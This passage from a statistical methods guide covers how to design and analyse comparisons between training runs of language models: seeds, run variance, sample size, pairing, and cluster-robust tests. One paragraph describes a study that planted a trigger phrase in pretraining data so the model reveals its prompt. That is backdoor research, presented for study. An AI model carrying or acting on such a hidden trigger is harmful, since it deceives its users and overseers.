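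The list should include the seeds, because a team that picks seeds as it goes can stop when it likes the results. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a comparison of two designs for game-playing agents, preregistered its seeds and used the same 30 for both designs. The list should leave out seeds used in development. The team chose its settings partly because they did well on those seeds, so their scores on them will tend to be too high. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026) never pools development seeds with the seeds used to confirm a result.

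### Failed runs and chosen seeds

Some runs will fail, and the team needs to decide how to handle them before it knows which arm they are in. A power cut has nothing to do with the training method, so the team can restart the run from its last saved state or repeat it with the same seed. A run that *diverges* (its training error shoots up and doesn't recover) is different, because the method may have caused the failure.

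Suppose the new method lowers the rate of endorsing false claims to 22% in eight runs out of ten, but the other two go wrong and end at 60%. Its average is about 30%, the same as the ordinary method's. If the team discards those two runs as obvious failures, it will report an improvement of eight points. That figure is correct for runs that succeed, but someone who uses the method doesn't know in advance whether their run will succeed.

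The safest rule is to score every run that finishes, however odd it looks, and report how many runs in each arm didn't finish. A team can reasonably exclude failed runs if users would notice the failure and retrain, but it should define failure by something users would see, such as a training error above a stated limit. The definition should be the same for both arms and shouldn't depend on the safety score. A failed run can still provide partial information. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* measures how much training a model needs to reach a certain level, so a run that doesn't reach that level within its training budget still shows that the model needs more than that budget. The paper includes such runs as lower bounds in some of its fits and leaves them out of others.

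Software bugs are a better reason to exclude runs. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, compared changes to the design of a small language model. One version predicted text suspiciously well because faulty code let it see the next word. Sengupta confirmed this by changing later words and checking whether earlier outputs changed, then fixed the code and used only runs made after the fix. The same test would have detected the bug in a run with a bad score. Teams tend to look harder for bugs when they dislike a result, so it helps to run the same checks on every model.

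Choosing the best seed is a milder version of dropping failures. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 5.7 points, the best of three runs that differ only in seed will on average beat the method's true mean by 4.8 points, the best of five by 6.6, and the best of ten by 8.8. If a team trains five models with a method that has no effect and compares the best of them with one ordinary model, it should therefore expect an apparent improvement of 6.6 points, which is more than the five points in the invented example. Taking the best of five in both arms removes this bias only if both methods vary equally from run to run; otherwise, it favours the method whose runs vary more.

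### Pairing runs

Blocking can also make a comparison more precise, if runs in the same block tend to have similar results. The simplest case is a pair, with one run from each arm. Let σ be the run-to-run standard deviation in both arms and $r$ the correlation between partners' run-level rates. The difference within one pair has a variance of $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2r\sigma^2$, so the average difference over $R$ pairs has a variance of

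$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)}{R}.$$

If $r$ is 0.5, pairing reduces the variance as much as doubling the number of runs would. If $r$ is negative, pairing makes the comparison less precise.

Pairing also leaves fewer degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. With three runs per arm, an unpaired analysis has four, two from each arm, while a paired analysis has two because it uses only three differences. The paired confidence interval must therefore extend 4.3 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 2.8. The table shows roughly how large $r$ must be before pairing narrows the interval.

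| Runs per arm | Standard errors each side, unpaired | Paired | $r$ needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 12.7 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.14 |

Partners can share a starting checkpoint or just a seed number, and the difference matters a great deal. Sellam and colleagues took their 25 copies of BERT and trained each a little further on text with the gendered pronouns swapped. The copies differed widely in how strongly they associated occupations with gender, with correlations from 0.1 to 0.7. Comparing each copy with its own later version took most of those differences out, and the average fell from 0.42 to 0.26, with a p-value of 0.001. (The later versions had also had 50,000 more steps of training. A stricter control would have given the originals 50,000 more steps on ordinary text.)

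Chang and colleagues attribute about 63% of the variance among models with the same data to the pretraining run. This suggests that pairing runs by base model would give an $r$ of about 0.63, if the intervention leaves the base model's influence intact. That would cut the variance of the estimated effect by more than half, but with three pairs the gain would barely make up for the lost degrees of freedom. (The correlation of 0.985 between models with the same data measures how alike two models are from prompt to prompt, whereas $r$ measures whether a base model with a high rate in one arm also has a high rate in the other.) Pairing of this kind needs runs that start from several different base models.

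The evidence on sharing a seed is mixed. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained a simulated government to set taxes, with and without the power to pay a basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. Correlations between paired runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one measure of wealth inequality, the 95% interval for the effect was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it. Sharma's explanation is that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the government settles into, and the extra power only adjusts the details. Sharma also says that pairing has no downside when the correlation is zero, which is true of the variance, but pairing still reduces the degrees of freedom.

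Language models may not behave like this. When Chang and colleagues gave two pretraining runs the same starting weights but different data orders, or the same data order but different starting weights, the resulting models were no more alike than models that shared neither. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, a change in rounding error was enough to make runs with the same seed admit failure at very different rates. Any real intervention disturbs training far more than rounding error does, so paired runs that share a seed would soon diverge, leaving $r$ close to zero.

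A pilot can estimate $r$ from the standard deviations of the rates in each arm, $s_A$ and $s_B$, and of the differences within pairs, $s_D$:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - s_D^2}{2 s_A s_B}.$$

But an estimate of $r$ is even rougher than an estimate of σ. With ten pairs and an estimated $r$ of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. Lu and colleagues paired their branches by seed and used three seeds. Their published standard deviations imply an $r$ of about 0.96 for the refusals lost in reinforcement learning, about 0.25 on one test of the preference training, and a negative value on another. Three pairs are too few to show whether any of these values of $r$ really differ.

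A more informative check for seeds is to train with one method several times using different seeds and several times using the same seed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports five runs of each kind. If the fixed-seed runs vary as much as the others, the seed controls very little and pairing on it can't help. In a deterministic set-up, the fixed-seed runs would produce identical models and the check wouldn't work, so the team should make a trivial change to each run, such as dividing the batches differently. Without good evidence that $r$ is large, a team should plan for $r = 0$. It can still reuse seeds across the arms and analyse the runs as unpaired, which is conservative as long as $r$ isn't negative.

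### Testing several interventions at once

A team can test two interventions in one experiment by using a *factorial design*. Suppose it wants to know whether filtering its training data helps, as well as whether the new method does. It can train three models with neither change, three with the new method alone, three with the filter alone, and three with both. All 12 runs then help estimate both effects, because six runs have the new method and six don't, and the same is true of the filter. The team can also estimate the interaction, which is how much one change alters the effect of the other, but its standard error is twice that of either average effect.

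Sengupta tested five changes to a small language model. Each change could be on or off, which gives 32 combinations. Sengupta trained 16 of these with two seeds each, for 32 runs in total, and measured how well each model predicted new text. Each change was on in 16 runs and off in the other 16. Testing the five changes one at a time with the same precision would have taken 96 runs, even with a shared control arm.

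The largest change reduced the prediction error by 0.098. The smallest seemed to reduce it by 0.019 when added alone to the basic model, but its average effect over the other combinations was close to zero, an increase of 0.002 with a standard error of 0.0013. A team that tests a safety intervention only on a plain model could similarly overestimate its benefit in a system that already has several others. Before running the second seed, Sengupta had estimated the noise from the spread of the effects. The repeated runs showed that this estimate was nearly six times too high, because many of the effects were real.

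Running only half the combinations makes some effects impossible to separate, a problem called *aliasing*. Sengupta chose the combinations with an odd number of changes switched on. Within that set, whether one change is on determines whether the number of others switched on is even or odd, so the effect of each change can't be separated from a joint effect of the other four. More seeds don't fix this. Joint effects of four changes are probably small, but if a team tested three interventions with only four combinations, each effect would be aliased with an interaction between the other two, which is much riskier to ignore.

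Safety behaviours will usually vary more between runs than Sengupta's outcome did. Sengupta's runs had a standard deviation of 0.0036, a small fraction of the larger effects. If the outcome had been Feng and colleagues' rate of admitting failure, which had a standard deviation of 18.5 points, the same 32 runs would have given a standard error of about 6.5 points for the effect of each change. The factorial design would still have been the most efficient way to use those runs.

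### Many experiments inside one run

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) put ten experiments into a single pretraining run. The researchers added invented facts to the training text to see whether the model learned them, answers to benchmark questions to see whether it remembered them, and a trigger phrase that made it reveal its prompt. Together, the experiments altered 1.8% of the 210 billion training tokens. Five of them repeated earlier studies that had each used their own training runs, and all five broadly reproduced the earlier results.

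If a team randomly chooses which of 1,000 invented facts go into the training text, each fact is a unit of assignment, much as each prompt is when a team tests a safety instruction. The comparison then has a large sample for a claim about that run. But it depends on *no interference*, meaning that treating one unit doesn't change the outcome for another. König and colleagues call this assumption strained in single-run designs, because training on each fact updates the same weights.

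Bordt and Pawelczyk propose a test for interference between experiments. They take a partly trained model, train it briefly on a heavy dose of one experiment's data, and measure the outcomes of all the others. With standard benchmarks, training on the answers to one science benchmark raised the score on a harder version by 6.2 points, so the test can detect interference. They found none among their own experiments, although the test was unsuitable for one of the ten. A short test could still miss effects that build up over a full run.

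They consider the approach best for outcomes that respond to small changes in the data, and advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour. That rules out much of what safety researchers study. A team can add a trigger phrase to a small part of the training data, but if it trains a model to be agreeable about medicine and frank about history, it can't assume that each habit will stay within its topic. Even if the experiments don't interfere with each other, all ten results come from one run and could differ in another. Repeating the whole run would replicate all ten experiments at once.

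## Choosing the number of runs and prompts

A team has to decide how many runs to train, preferably before it sees any results. The plan takes five steps:

1. Choose the smallest effect that would matter.
2. Find a cautious value for the run-to-run standard deviation.
3. Calculate the number of runs per arm.
4. Choose the number of prompts per run.
5. Simulate the whole experiment to check its power.

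If the team needs more runs than its budget allows, it can calculate the smallest effect it could detect with the runs it can do, then decide whether the experiment is still worth doing.

### The smallest effect that matters

The smallest effect worth detecting is the smallest change that would alter a decision. For example, if a new method adds a day to every training run, a team might adopt it only if it lowers the rate of endorsing false claims by at least 5 points. Knopov and Shvai set their threshold this way for a new technique to train image models. A gain below 0.01 on their accuracy measure wouldn't have justified the extra code and tuning, although enough runs could detect much smaller gains.

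The effect seen in a pilot is a poor basis for choosing the number of runs and prompts. An effect estimated from a handful of runs is mostly noise, and teams tend to follow up the pilots that came out well, so the estimate is usually too high.

### Runs per arm

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the run-level rates within an arm, $R$ the number of runs per arm, and $\Delta$ the smallest effect that matters. The difference between the two arms' averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/R}$. With plenty of runs, a test at the 5% level reports an effect when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed difference varies around the true one, and 20% of the time it falls more than 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, the true effect must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors:

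$$\Delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,s\sqrt{2/R}.$$

Solving for $R$ gives

$$R = 2(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, and the 15.7 becomes 21.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, show how to calculate the number of runs needed to detect a given difference between reinforcement learning methods. Verma (2026) applies this calculation in *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning. With a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point difference takes 44, and a 2-point difference takes 99. Verma warns that the standard deviation must be measured between independent runs, not between one run's checkpoints or between prompts. *On Randomness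 in Agentic Evals* (2026) uses the same calculation and gets nine runs for a 2-point improvement, but its runs are repeated evaluations of a finished agent, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points.

With few runs, the cut-off is higher than 1.96, so the formula gives too small an answer. A simple correction is to add one run per arm before rounding up, which works well down to about four runs. The corrected formula gives these results for the two behaviours that Feng and colleagues measured over 20 runs:

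- For admitting failure, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points, a 20-point change needs 15 runs per arm, and a 10-point change needs 55.
- For solving the puzzle, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, a 10-point change needs 5.

The next table works backwards, using the exact distribution of the test statistic.

| Runs per arm | Minimum detectable effect, in standard deviations | Admitting failure (points) | Solving the puzzle (points) |
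|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | over 100 | 27 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 57 | 14 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 37 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 25 | 6 |
| 15 | 1.1 | 20 | 5 |
| 55 | 0.5 | 10 | 3 |

With three runs per arm, the smallest change in the rate of admitting failure that the experiment would reliably detect is 57 percentage points, or 42 without the correction. The models admitted failure 63% of the time on average, so a 57-point rise is impossible, and the experiment would reliably detect only a fall to about 6% or lower.

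Knopov and Shvai recommend planning at least five runs per method, because the approximations were unreliable below that in their simulations. The uncorrected formula can give a sample size of one run. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) measured how much speech recognition error rates differ between demographic groups. Their planning table lists one seed per configuration for several comparisons, but one run per arm provides no estimate of the variation between runs.

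### Arms that vary by different amounts

If the arms have different standard deviations, $s_A^2 + s_B^2$ replaces $2s^2$. In Feng and colleagues' experiment with a penalty on drifting from the starting model, the standard deviations were 18.9 points without the penalty and 8.9 with it. Detecting a 20-point difference in average admission rates would take about 10 runs per arm, compared with about 15 if both arms had the larger standard deviation.

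The more variable arm should also get more of the runs. For a fixed total, the most precise split is in proportion to the arms' standard deviations, here about two to one, which saves roughly 11% of the runs compared with an equal split. *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters* (Copas and Hooper, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for medical trials and gives more clusters to the arm with the higher ρ. If both arms vary equally but one method's runs cost four times as much, the more expensive arm should get half as many runs as the other.

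Reducing the standard deviation can take less compute than adding runs. Verma found that training with weights compressed to four bits cut the standard deviation to about a third, which lowered the requirement from 56 runs to about 7. But an effect found this way may not hold for ordinary training. Pairing runs also helps if the runs in each pair give similar results.

### A cautious standard deviation

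A team will usually take $s$ from a pilot, and a pilot is more likely to underestimate the variance than to overestimate it, because the distribution of variance estimates is skewed, with many somewhat too low and a few far too high. An underestimate makes the experiment too small, which is worse than the wasted money from an overestimate.

Knopov and Shvai tested how well a small pilot predicts the number of runs needed, using 1,000 small image classifiers trained by one procedure. They repeatedly drew a pilot of five runs per method, calculated the number of runs needed for 80% power, and drew that many new runs. They were testing whether two methods were equivalent, which requires a calculation similar to the one for testing whether they differ. About two-thirds of the pilots led to experiments that were too small, and the power achieved was 60% to 66%. Part of the shortfall came from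 rare bad runs, which small pilots often miss. Even a pilot of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5%.

Their remedy was to plan with an upper confidence limit for the variance, one that should exceed the true value 80% of the time. This raised the power to between 78% and 80%, at about one and a half times the total cost. For normally distributed rates, the limit amounts to these multipliers:

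| Pilot | Multiply the standard deviation by | Multiply the runs by |
|---|---|---|
| 3 runs of one method | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 5 runs of one method, or 3 of each of two | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 runs of each of two methods | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 runs of one method | 1.2 | 1.4 |

For Feng and colleagues' 20 runs, this raises the standard deviation from 18.5 points to 21.8, so detecting a 20-point change takes 20 runs per arm instead of 15. If the invented team treats its first six models as a pilot, detecting a 5-point effect takes 22 runs per arm with the pilot's own standard deviation and 50 with the raised one. Even the raised figure can be too low. The limit exceeded the true variance for only 61% of Knopov and Shvai's pilots, probably because their classifiers' results were far from normally distributed.

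Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that such plans are rough. They list 94 seeds for one comparison of accents, but say the figure means "more than anyone will train". They estimated the spread from six runs, so by the usual confidence interval for a standard deviation, the true requirement could be anywhere from about 36 to 560 seeds. For another measure, the requirement fell from five seeds to one when they roughly doubled the training data, which also suggests that these values don't transfer well between set-ups.

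The pilot should come before the main experiments. The fine-tuning study *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* recommends this after finding that the variation between its three seeds was larger than the effect of any data or recipe change it tested.

### Scores per run

Extra scores per run are easy to collect, but quadrupling the responses per run in Feng and colleagues' experiment would lower the standard error by only about 1% for admitting failure and about 9% for solving puzzles, even if every extra response came from a new puzzle. With three runs per arm, unlimited responses would lower the minimum detectable effect for admitting failure from 57 points to 56.

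*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes the same limit for medical trials, and Ginjala and colleagues saw it in speech recognition. When they expanded a set of accented recordings from 2,333 to 8,998, the confidence interval for a single model became one-ninth as wide, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

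The best number of scores depends on what runs and scores cost. Suppose training a run costs $C$, each score costs $c$, and each run gets $m$ scores. An arm with a budget of $B$ can have $R = B/(C + mc)$ runs. With $\sigma^2$ as the total variance of a score, the variance of the arm's average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{R}\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{B}\,(C + mc)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

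Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on $m$. One is $mc\rho$, which grows with $m$, and the other is $C(1-\rho)/m$, which shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

At $50 per run and $0.01 per score, $m^*$ is about 175 for admitting failure, with a ρ of 0.14, and about 840 for solving puzzles, with a ρ of 0.007. Scoring each run would cost $1.75 for admitting failure and $8.40 for solving puzzles.

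The number of scores per run doesn't need to be exact. With 500 scores per run, the variance for a given budget is within 4% of the minimum for both behaviours. But collecting 5,000 scores per run for a behaviour with a ρ of 0.14 would double the cost of each run for almost no benefit. With $1,500 per arm, the team could train 15 runs with 5,000 scores each or 28 runs with 175 each, and the second design's standard error is about 26% lower. The best number of scores grows with the square root of the cost of a run. At $5,000 per run, it rises to about 1,750 for admitting failure.

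These figures assume one response to each of $m$ different prompts. If the runs share prompts, the best number is somewhat lower.

### When to use more prompts

A rare behaviour needs more scores per run. Suppose it occurs in 0.5% of responses, and its rate varies across runs with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points. Then ρ is about 0.0013, and at the same prices the best number of scores per run is about 2,000, enough to expect ten occurrences in each run. With 175 scores per run, about 40% of runs would show no occurrences, and a test that assumes the rates are roughly normally distributed would be hard to trust.

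More prompts are also necessary if the effect varies a lot between prompts and the team wants to generalise beyond the ones it uses. For 80% power, the total standard error can be at most $\Delta/2.8$, so even with unlimited runs the number of prompts must be at least

$$P = 7.85\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{effect}}}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

If the effect has a standard deviation of 30 points across prompts and the team wants to detect an average effect of 10 points, it needs at least 71 prompts. That number is enough only if there is no variation between runs. To limit prompts to a tenth of the permitted variance, the team would need about 700. As before, $P$ counts scenarios, not rewordings of them.

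### Checking the plan by simulation

The formulas assume roughly normal run-level rates and a simple test. A simulation can use more realistic assumptions and the exact test the team plans to run:

```
repeat 5,000 times:
    for each prompt p:
        v[p] = random prompt effect
        w[p] = random deviation of the treatment effect on p
    for each arm:
        for each run r in the arm:
            u = random run effect
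            for each prompt p:
                z = random run-by-prompt effect
                x = base + u + v[p] + z
                if the arm is new: x = x + effect + w[p]
                q = 1 / (1 + exp(-x))
                draw K scores, each 1 with probability q, else 0
            rate[arm, r] = average of the run's scores
    apply the planned test
    record whether it gives p < 0.05
power = share of repetitions with p < 0.05
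```

The effects are on the log-odds scale, and the second-to-last line of the inner loop converts them to a probability between 0 and 1. On this scale, Feng and colleagues estimate the standard deviation of the run effect at 0.86 for admitting failure and 0.17 for solving puzzles. The team should adjust the inputs until the simulated runs have the average and spread the team expects, and the arms' average rates differ by the smallest amount that matters.

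Running the simulation first with no effect is a useful check, because the test should then give a false positive about 5% of the time. If the rate is clearly higher, the test may not account for variation in the effect between prompts. For a claim about a fixed set of prompts, the team should draw `v` and `w` once and reuse them in every repetition.

A simulation can also show that a test has no chance of reaching statistical significance. Lamberti notes that a permutation test on six paired programming tasks can't give a p-value below 0.031, or below 0.19 after correction for testing six groups of tasks.

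The distribution used to draw `u` needs the most thought, because run effects may not be normal. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of agents trained with reinforcement learning, about 40% of runs on the hardest task scored near 0.09 and the rest near 0.80. With only ten runs, the evidence for two separate groups is modest. If the pattern is real, the standard deviation is about 0.35, yet there is a 28% chance that all three runs in a pilot would fall in the same group and appear to hardly differ. A team that suspects its runs form two groups should draw `u` from a distribution with two groups.

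The same study trained models on three separate draws of data, with eight seeds per draw. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and most of the rest came from the data draw and from unexplained differences between runs. If several runs in an arm will use the same dataset, the simulation should therefore include a dataset effect that those runs share.

### Adding runs after looking at the results

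Suppose the team trains five runs per arm, finds a p-value of 0.09, then trains five more and tests again. If it would have stopped at a p-value below 0.05 the first time, it had two chances of a false positive, which raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 8%. With five equally spaced tests, the rate is about 14%.

Testing the results partway through the planned runs, as well as at the end, raises the chance of a false positive. The team can allow for this by planning the tests in advance and using a stricter threshold. With two tests, a threshold of about 2.9% for each keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%. These figures come from large-sample theory, so a team with few runs should include the extra tests in its simulation.

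A simpler solution is to treat the first batch as a pilot and test only new runs. Feng and colleagues did something close to this with their 7-billion-parameter model. After 11 pairs of runs showed that the penalty made admission rates more consistent, they chose the remaining eight pairs in advance and left the training and evaluation unchanged. The eight new pairs showed the same effect, and they are a clean test because the earlier result did not influence them. The combined figures for all 19 pairs are more precise, but they include the data that prompted the follow-up.

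Knopov and Shvai also recommend leaving pilot runs out of the final test. An alternative is to keep them and use only their variance to decide how many more runs to train, which medical researchers call an *internal pilot*. This is less risky than basing that decision on the observed effect, but the number of runs still depends on the data. According to the review *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, it isn't known when an interim estimate of ρ is stable enough for this purpose.

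### What a null result can say

With three runs per arm and a standard deviation of 18.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between arms extends about 42 points either side of the estimate. Even if the two arms have equal average scores, the experiment rules out only effects larger than about 42 points. It would miss a true 20-point effect about 82% of the time. Statistically significant results would usually exaggerate that effect, because an observed difference of 20 points would rarely pass the test.

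Lamberti's study usefully reports minimum detectable effects in place of its original power calculation, which wrongly treated repeated attempts at the same task as independent. In a follow-up on 18 tasks, a change of wording seemed to raise one model's success rate by 27.6 points, but the minimum detectable effect was 34.9 points. Lamberti concludes that the experiment can neither show nor rule out an effect of that size. In such cases, the confidence interval is the most informative result to report, because power calculated afterwards from the observed effect only restates the p-value.

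To claim that two methods are practically the same, a team needs an *equivalence test*. It chooses a margin $\delta$ in advance and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. If the methods are truly identical, 80% power requires about

$$R = 17.1\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs per arm, again with a small correction. Showing that two methods agree to within 10 points on admitting failure would take about 60 runs per arm, slightly more than detecting a 10-point difference.

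Knopov and Shvai applied this to an earlier experiment of Knopov's, which had failed to establish that two methods were equivalent using two runs of each. Even if the methods were identical, the test had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence. Twelve runs per method would have raised that chance to 80%. If the true difference was the one observed, a little over half the equivalence margin, an 80% chance would have required about 42 runs per method.

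## Analysing the results

Suppose the team in the first example repeats its experiment with eight new training runs, four per arm, and 400 prompts that every run answers once. The runs endorse false claims at these rates:

| | Run-level rates | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 30%, 42%, 36%, 48% | 39% | 7.7 points |
| New method | 22%, 34%, 20%, 32% | 27% | 7.0 points |

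The average is 12 percentage points lower with the new method. Common tests of that difference, applied to the same eight models, give p-values from below 10⁻¹² to 0.11.

### Run-level t-tests

The tiny p-value comes from treating all 3,200 scores as independent. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.39 \times 0.61}{1600} + \frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{1600}} = 0.016,$$

or 1.6 points, which puts the difference 7.3 standard errors from zero. But the run-level rates have about ten times the variance that 400 independent scores per run would give them, so this standard error is too small by a factor of about three.

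The simplest valid analysis is a t-test on the eight run-level rates. Using the variances of the rates within each arm, 0.0060 and 0.0049, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0060}{4} + \frac{0.0049}{4}} = 0.052.$$

The difference is now 2.3 standard errors from zero. With six degrees of freedom, three from each arm, the p-value is 0.06 and the 95% interval runs from −25 to +1 points. Reporting this as "no significant effect" would be misleading, because almost all of the interval is on the side of improvement. The result is moderate evidence that the new method helps, but the size of the improvement remains very uncertain.

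The t-test weights every run equally, even if some runs have more scores than others. This is usually close to ideal. In this dataset, the ideal weight for a run with 800 scores would be only about 5% higher than for a run with 400, because most of the variation is between runs.

If the team paired its runs in advance, for example by base model, it should run the t-test on the differences within pairs. It must not choose the pairs after seeing the results. Pairing the ordinary and new runs in order of score, lowest with lowest, gives a p-value of 0.002, while pairing them in the opposite order gives 0.20. The average difference is 12 points either way, but the differences look more consistent in the first pairing.

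### Permutation tests

A t-test assumes that run-level rates are roughly normally distributed, and four runs per arm are too few to check this. A *permutation test* doesn't need the assumption. If the new method changes nothing, each run would have had the same rate under either label, so the team can relabel the runs in every possible way, with four as "new" and four as "ordinary", and see how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one.

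There are 70 ways to label four of the eight runs "new". In four of them, the runs labelled "new" average at least 12 points lower than the others. One of these is the real labelling, and the other three combine the runs at 20%, 22% and 30% with the one at 32%, 34% or 36%. Four more labellings give a difference of at least 12 points in the other direction. The two-sided p-value is therefore 8/70, or 0.11.

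The number of relabellings limits how small the p-value can be:

| Runs per arm | Smallest two-sided p, unpaired | Smallest two-sided p, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

With three runs per arm, a permutation test can't reach the 5% level even if the rate drops from 90% to zero in every run. Pairing makes this worse because the team can only swap labels within pairs, so five pairs give 32 relabellings, compared with 252 for the same runs unpaired.

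The same test can produce a confidence interval. The team assumes that the new method shifts every run's rate by some fixed amount, subtracts that amount from the four new rates, and repeats the test. The interval runs from −28 to +4 points, the range of shifts that the test does not reject at the 5% level. Its confidence level is about 97%, because 70 relabellings don't allow exactly 95%.

*Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, warns that permutation tests are not always exact. Exactness depends on the labels being interchangeable, which they aren't if the team trained one arm in March and the other in May. The relabellings should also follow the original assignment, so a team that randomised within machines should swap labels only within machines.

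Software differs on whether to count the real assignment. Leaving it out gives 7/69, or 0.10, here. MacKinnon and colleagues note that including it is more conservative and seems to be more popular.

### Clustered standard errors

Teams often prefer a regression on the individual scores, which can include other variables, such as the type of prompt. Its standard errors have to allow for correlation within runs. A *cluster-robust* standard error does this in the same way as Miller's formula for related prompts, but with runs as the groups:

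1. Subtract the arm's average from each score to get its residual.
2. Add up the residuals in each run. The first ordinary run has a rate of 30% in an arm that averages 39%, so its total is 400 × (0.30 − 0.39) = −36. The other three ordinary runs have totals of +12, −12 and +36, and the new runs have −20, +28, −28 and +20.
3. Square the totals and add them up within each arm, which gives 2,880 and 2,368.
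4. Divide each sum by the square of the number of scores in the arm, 1,600², then add the two results and take the square root.

The resulting standard error is 0.045, or 4.5 points. It is still too small, because the residuals measure distance from the arm's observed average, which moves towards whatever runs the arm happens to contain. With $R$ runs per arm, the squared totals average $(R-1)/R$ of their proper size, or three-quarters with four runs. Researchers have proposed several corrections, usually known by short codes. The last column of the table shows how often each version would give a false positive with four runs per arm and a 5% threshold, if run-level rates are normally distributed and equally variable in both arms.

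| Version | Standard error (points) | Compared with | p-value | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR0, no correction | 4.5 | normal distribution | 0.008 | 14% |
| CR1, the usual software default | 4.8 | t, 7 degrees of freedom | 0.04 | 7% |
| CR2, Bell–McCaffrey | 5.2 | t, 6 degrees of freedom | 0.06 | 5% |
| CR3, jackknife | 5.6 | t, 7 degrees of freedom | 0.07 | 4% |

A team that clusters by run and accepts the software's default would thus report a significant result at p = 0.04, although a t-test on the same rates gives 0.06. With three runs per arm, the uncorrected version would give a false positive 18.5% of the time, the same rate found for uncorrected generalised estimating equations in simulated medical trials with six clusters. The economists Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008) warned in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* that standard tests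 can reject too often with five to thirty clusters, a range that includes nearly every experiment on training runs.

The CR2 correction, which Bell and McCaffrey proposed in 2002, scales up each run's residuals to undo the shrinkage. It then calculates the degrees of freedom from the layout of the data instead of using the number of clusters minus one. With equal arms and equal numbers of scores per run, the result is identical to the run-level t-test. CR2 is more useful when the layout is uneven. With two new models and six ordinary ones, the team would still have eight runs, but the degrees of freedom would fall from 6 to about 1.7, and the interval would extend about 5 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 2.4.

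*Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (Pustejovsky and Tipton, 2016) reports that CR2 tests nearly always keep false positives at or below the intended rate when there are more than 4 or 5 degrees of freedom. Below that, the t-distribution can be a poor approximation. Three runs per arm give 4 degrees of freedom, but the t-distribution is still exact if the experiment is balanced and the rates are normally distributed with equal variance in both arms. There is much more reason to doubt a result with two degrees of freedom from an uneven layout.

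MacKinnon and colleagues tend to favour CR3. To calculate it, the team leaves out one run at a time and measures how much the estimated effect changes. The eight resulting estimates are also worth reporting. In this dataset they range from −15 to −9 points, so no single run is responsible for the result.

Pesaran and Xie (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections*, derive a corrected estimator whose bias shrinks as 1/G², compared with 1/G for the ordinary estimator, where G is the number of clusters. In their simulations, it generally performs better than the conventional and jackknife versions and about as well as the wild bootstrap.

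The team should apply these corrections with runs as the clusters, since it assigned the methods to whole runs. To generalise beyond its 400 prompts, it can cluster by both runs and prompts:

$$V = V_{\text{run}} + V_{\text{prompt}} - V_{\text{run×prompt}}.$$

The last term subtracts the variation that the first two terms both count. Since both arms share the same prompts, clustering by prompt mainly adds the variation in the method's effect across prompts. If that effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across unrelated prompts, including this variation raises the standard error only from 5.2 to 5.3 points. The theory behind two-way clustering is less settled than the theory behind clustering by a single grouping, and with few runs the formula can produce a negative variance.

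### The wild cluster bootstrap

A *bootstrap* generates artificial datasets from the real one and uses them to judge how much a result would vary. Cameron and colleagues' method for clustered data has become the standard in economics under the name *wild cluster bootstrap*. In the team's experiment it works like this:

1. Assume the new method has no effect, so that all eight runs share one average, 33%. Calculate each score's residual from that average.
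2. Toss a coin for each run. On heads, keep all its residuals as they are; on tails, reverse the sign of every one.
3. Add the residuals back to 33% to make an artificial dataset.
4. Calculate the difference between the arms, divided by its clustered standard error.
5. Repeat, and count how often this ratio is larger than the real one, ignoring its sign.

All the residuals in a run change sign together, so the artificial datasets keep the correlation within runs. Their standard errors also tend to have the same flaw as those from the real dataset, so comparing the real ratio with the artificial ratios largely corrects for it.

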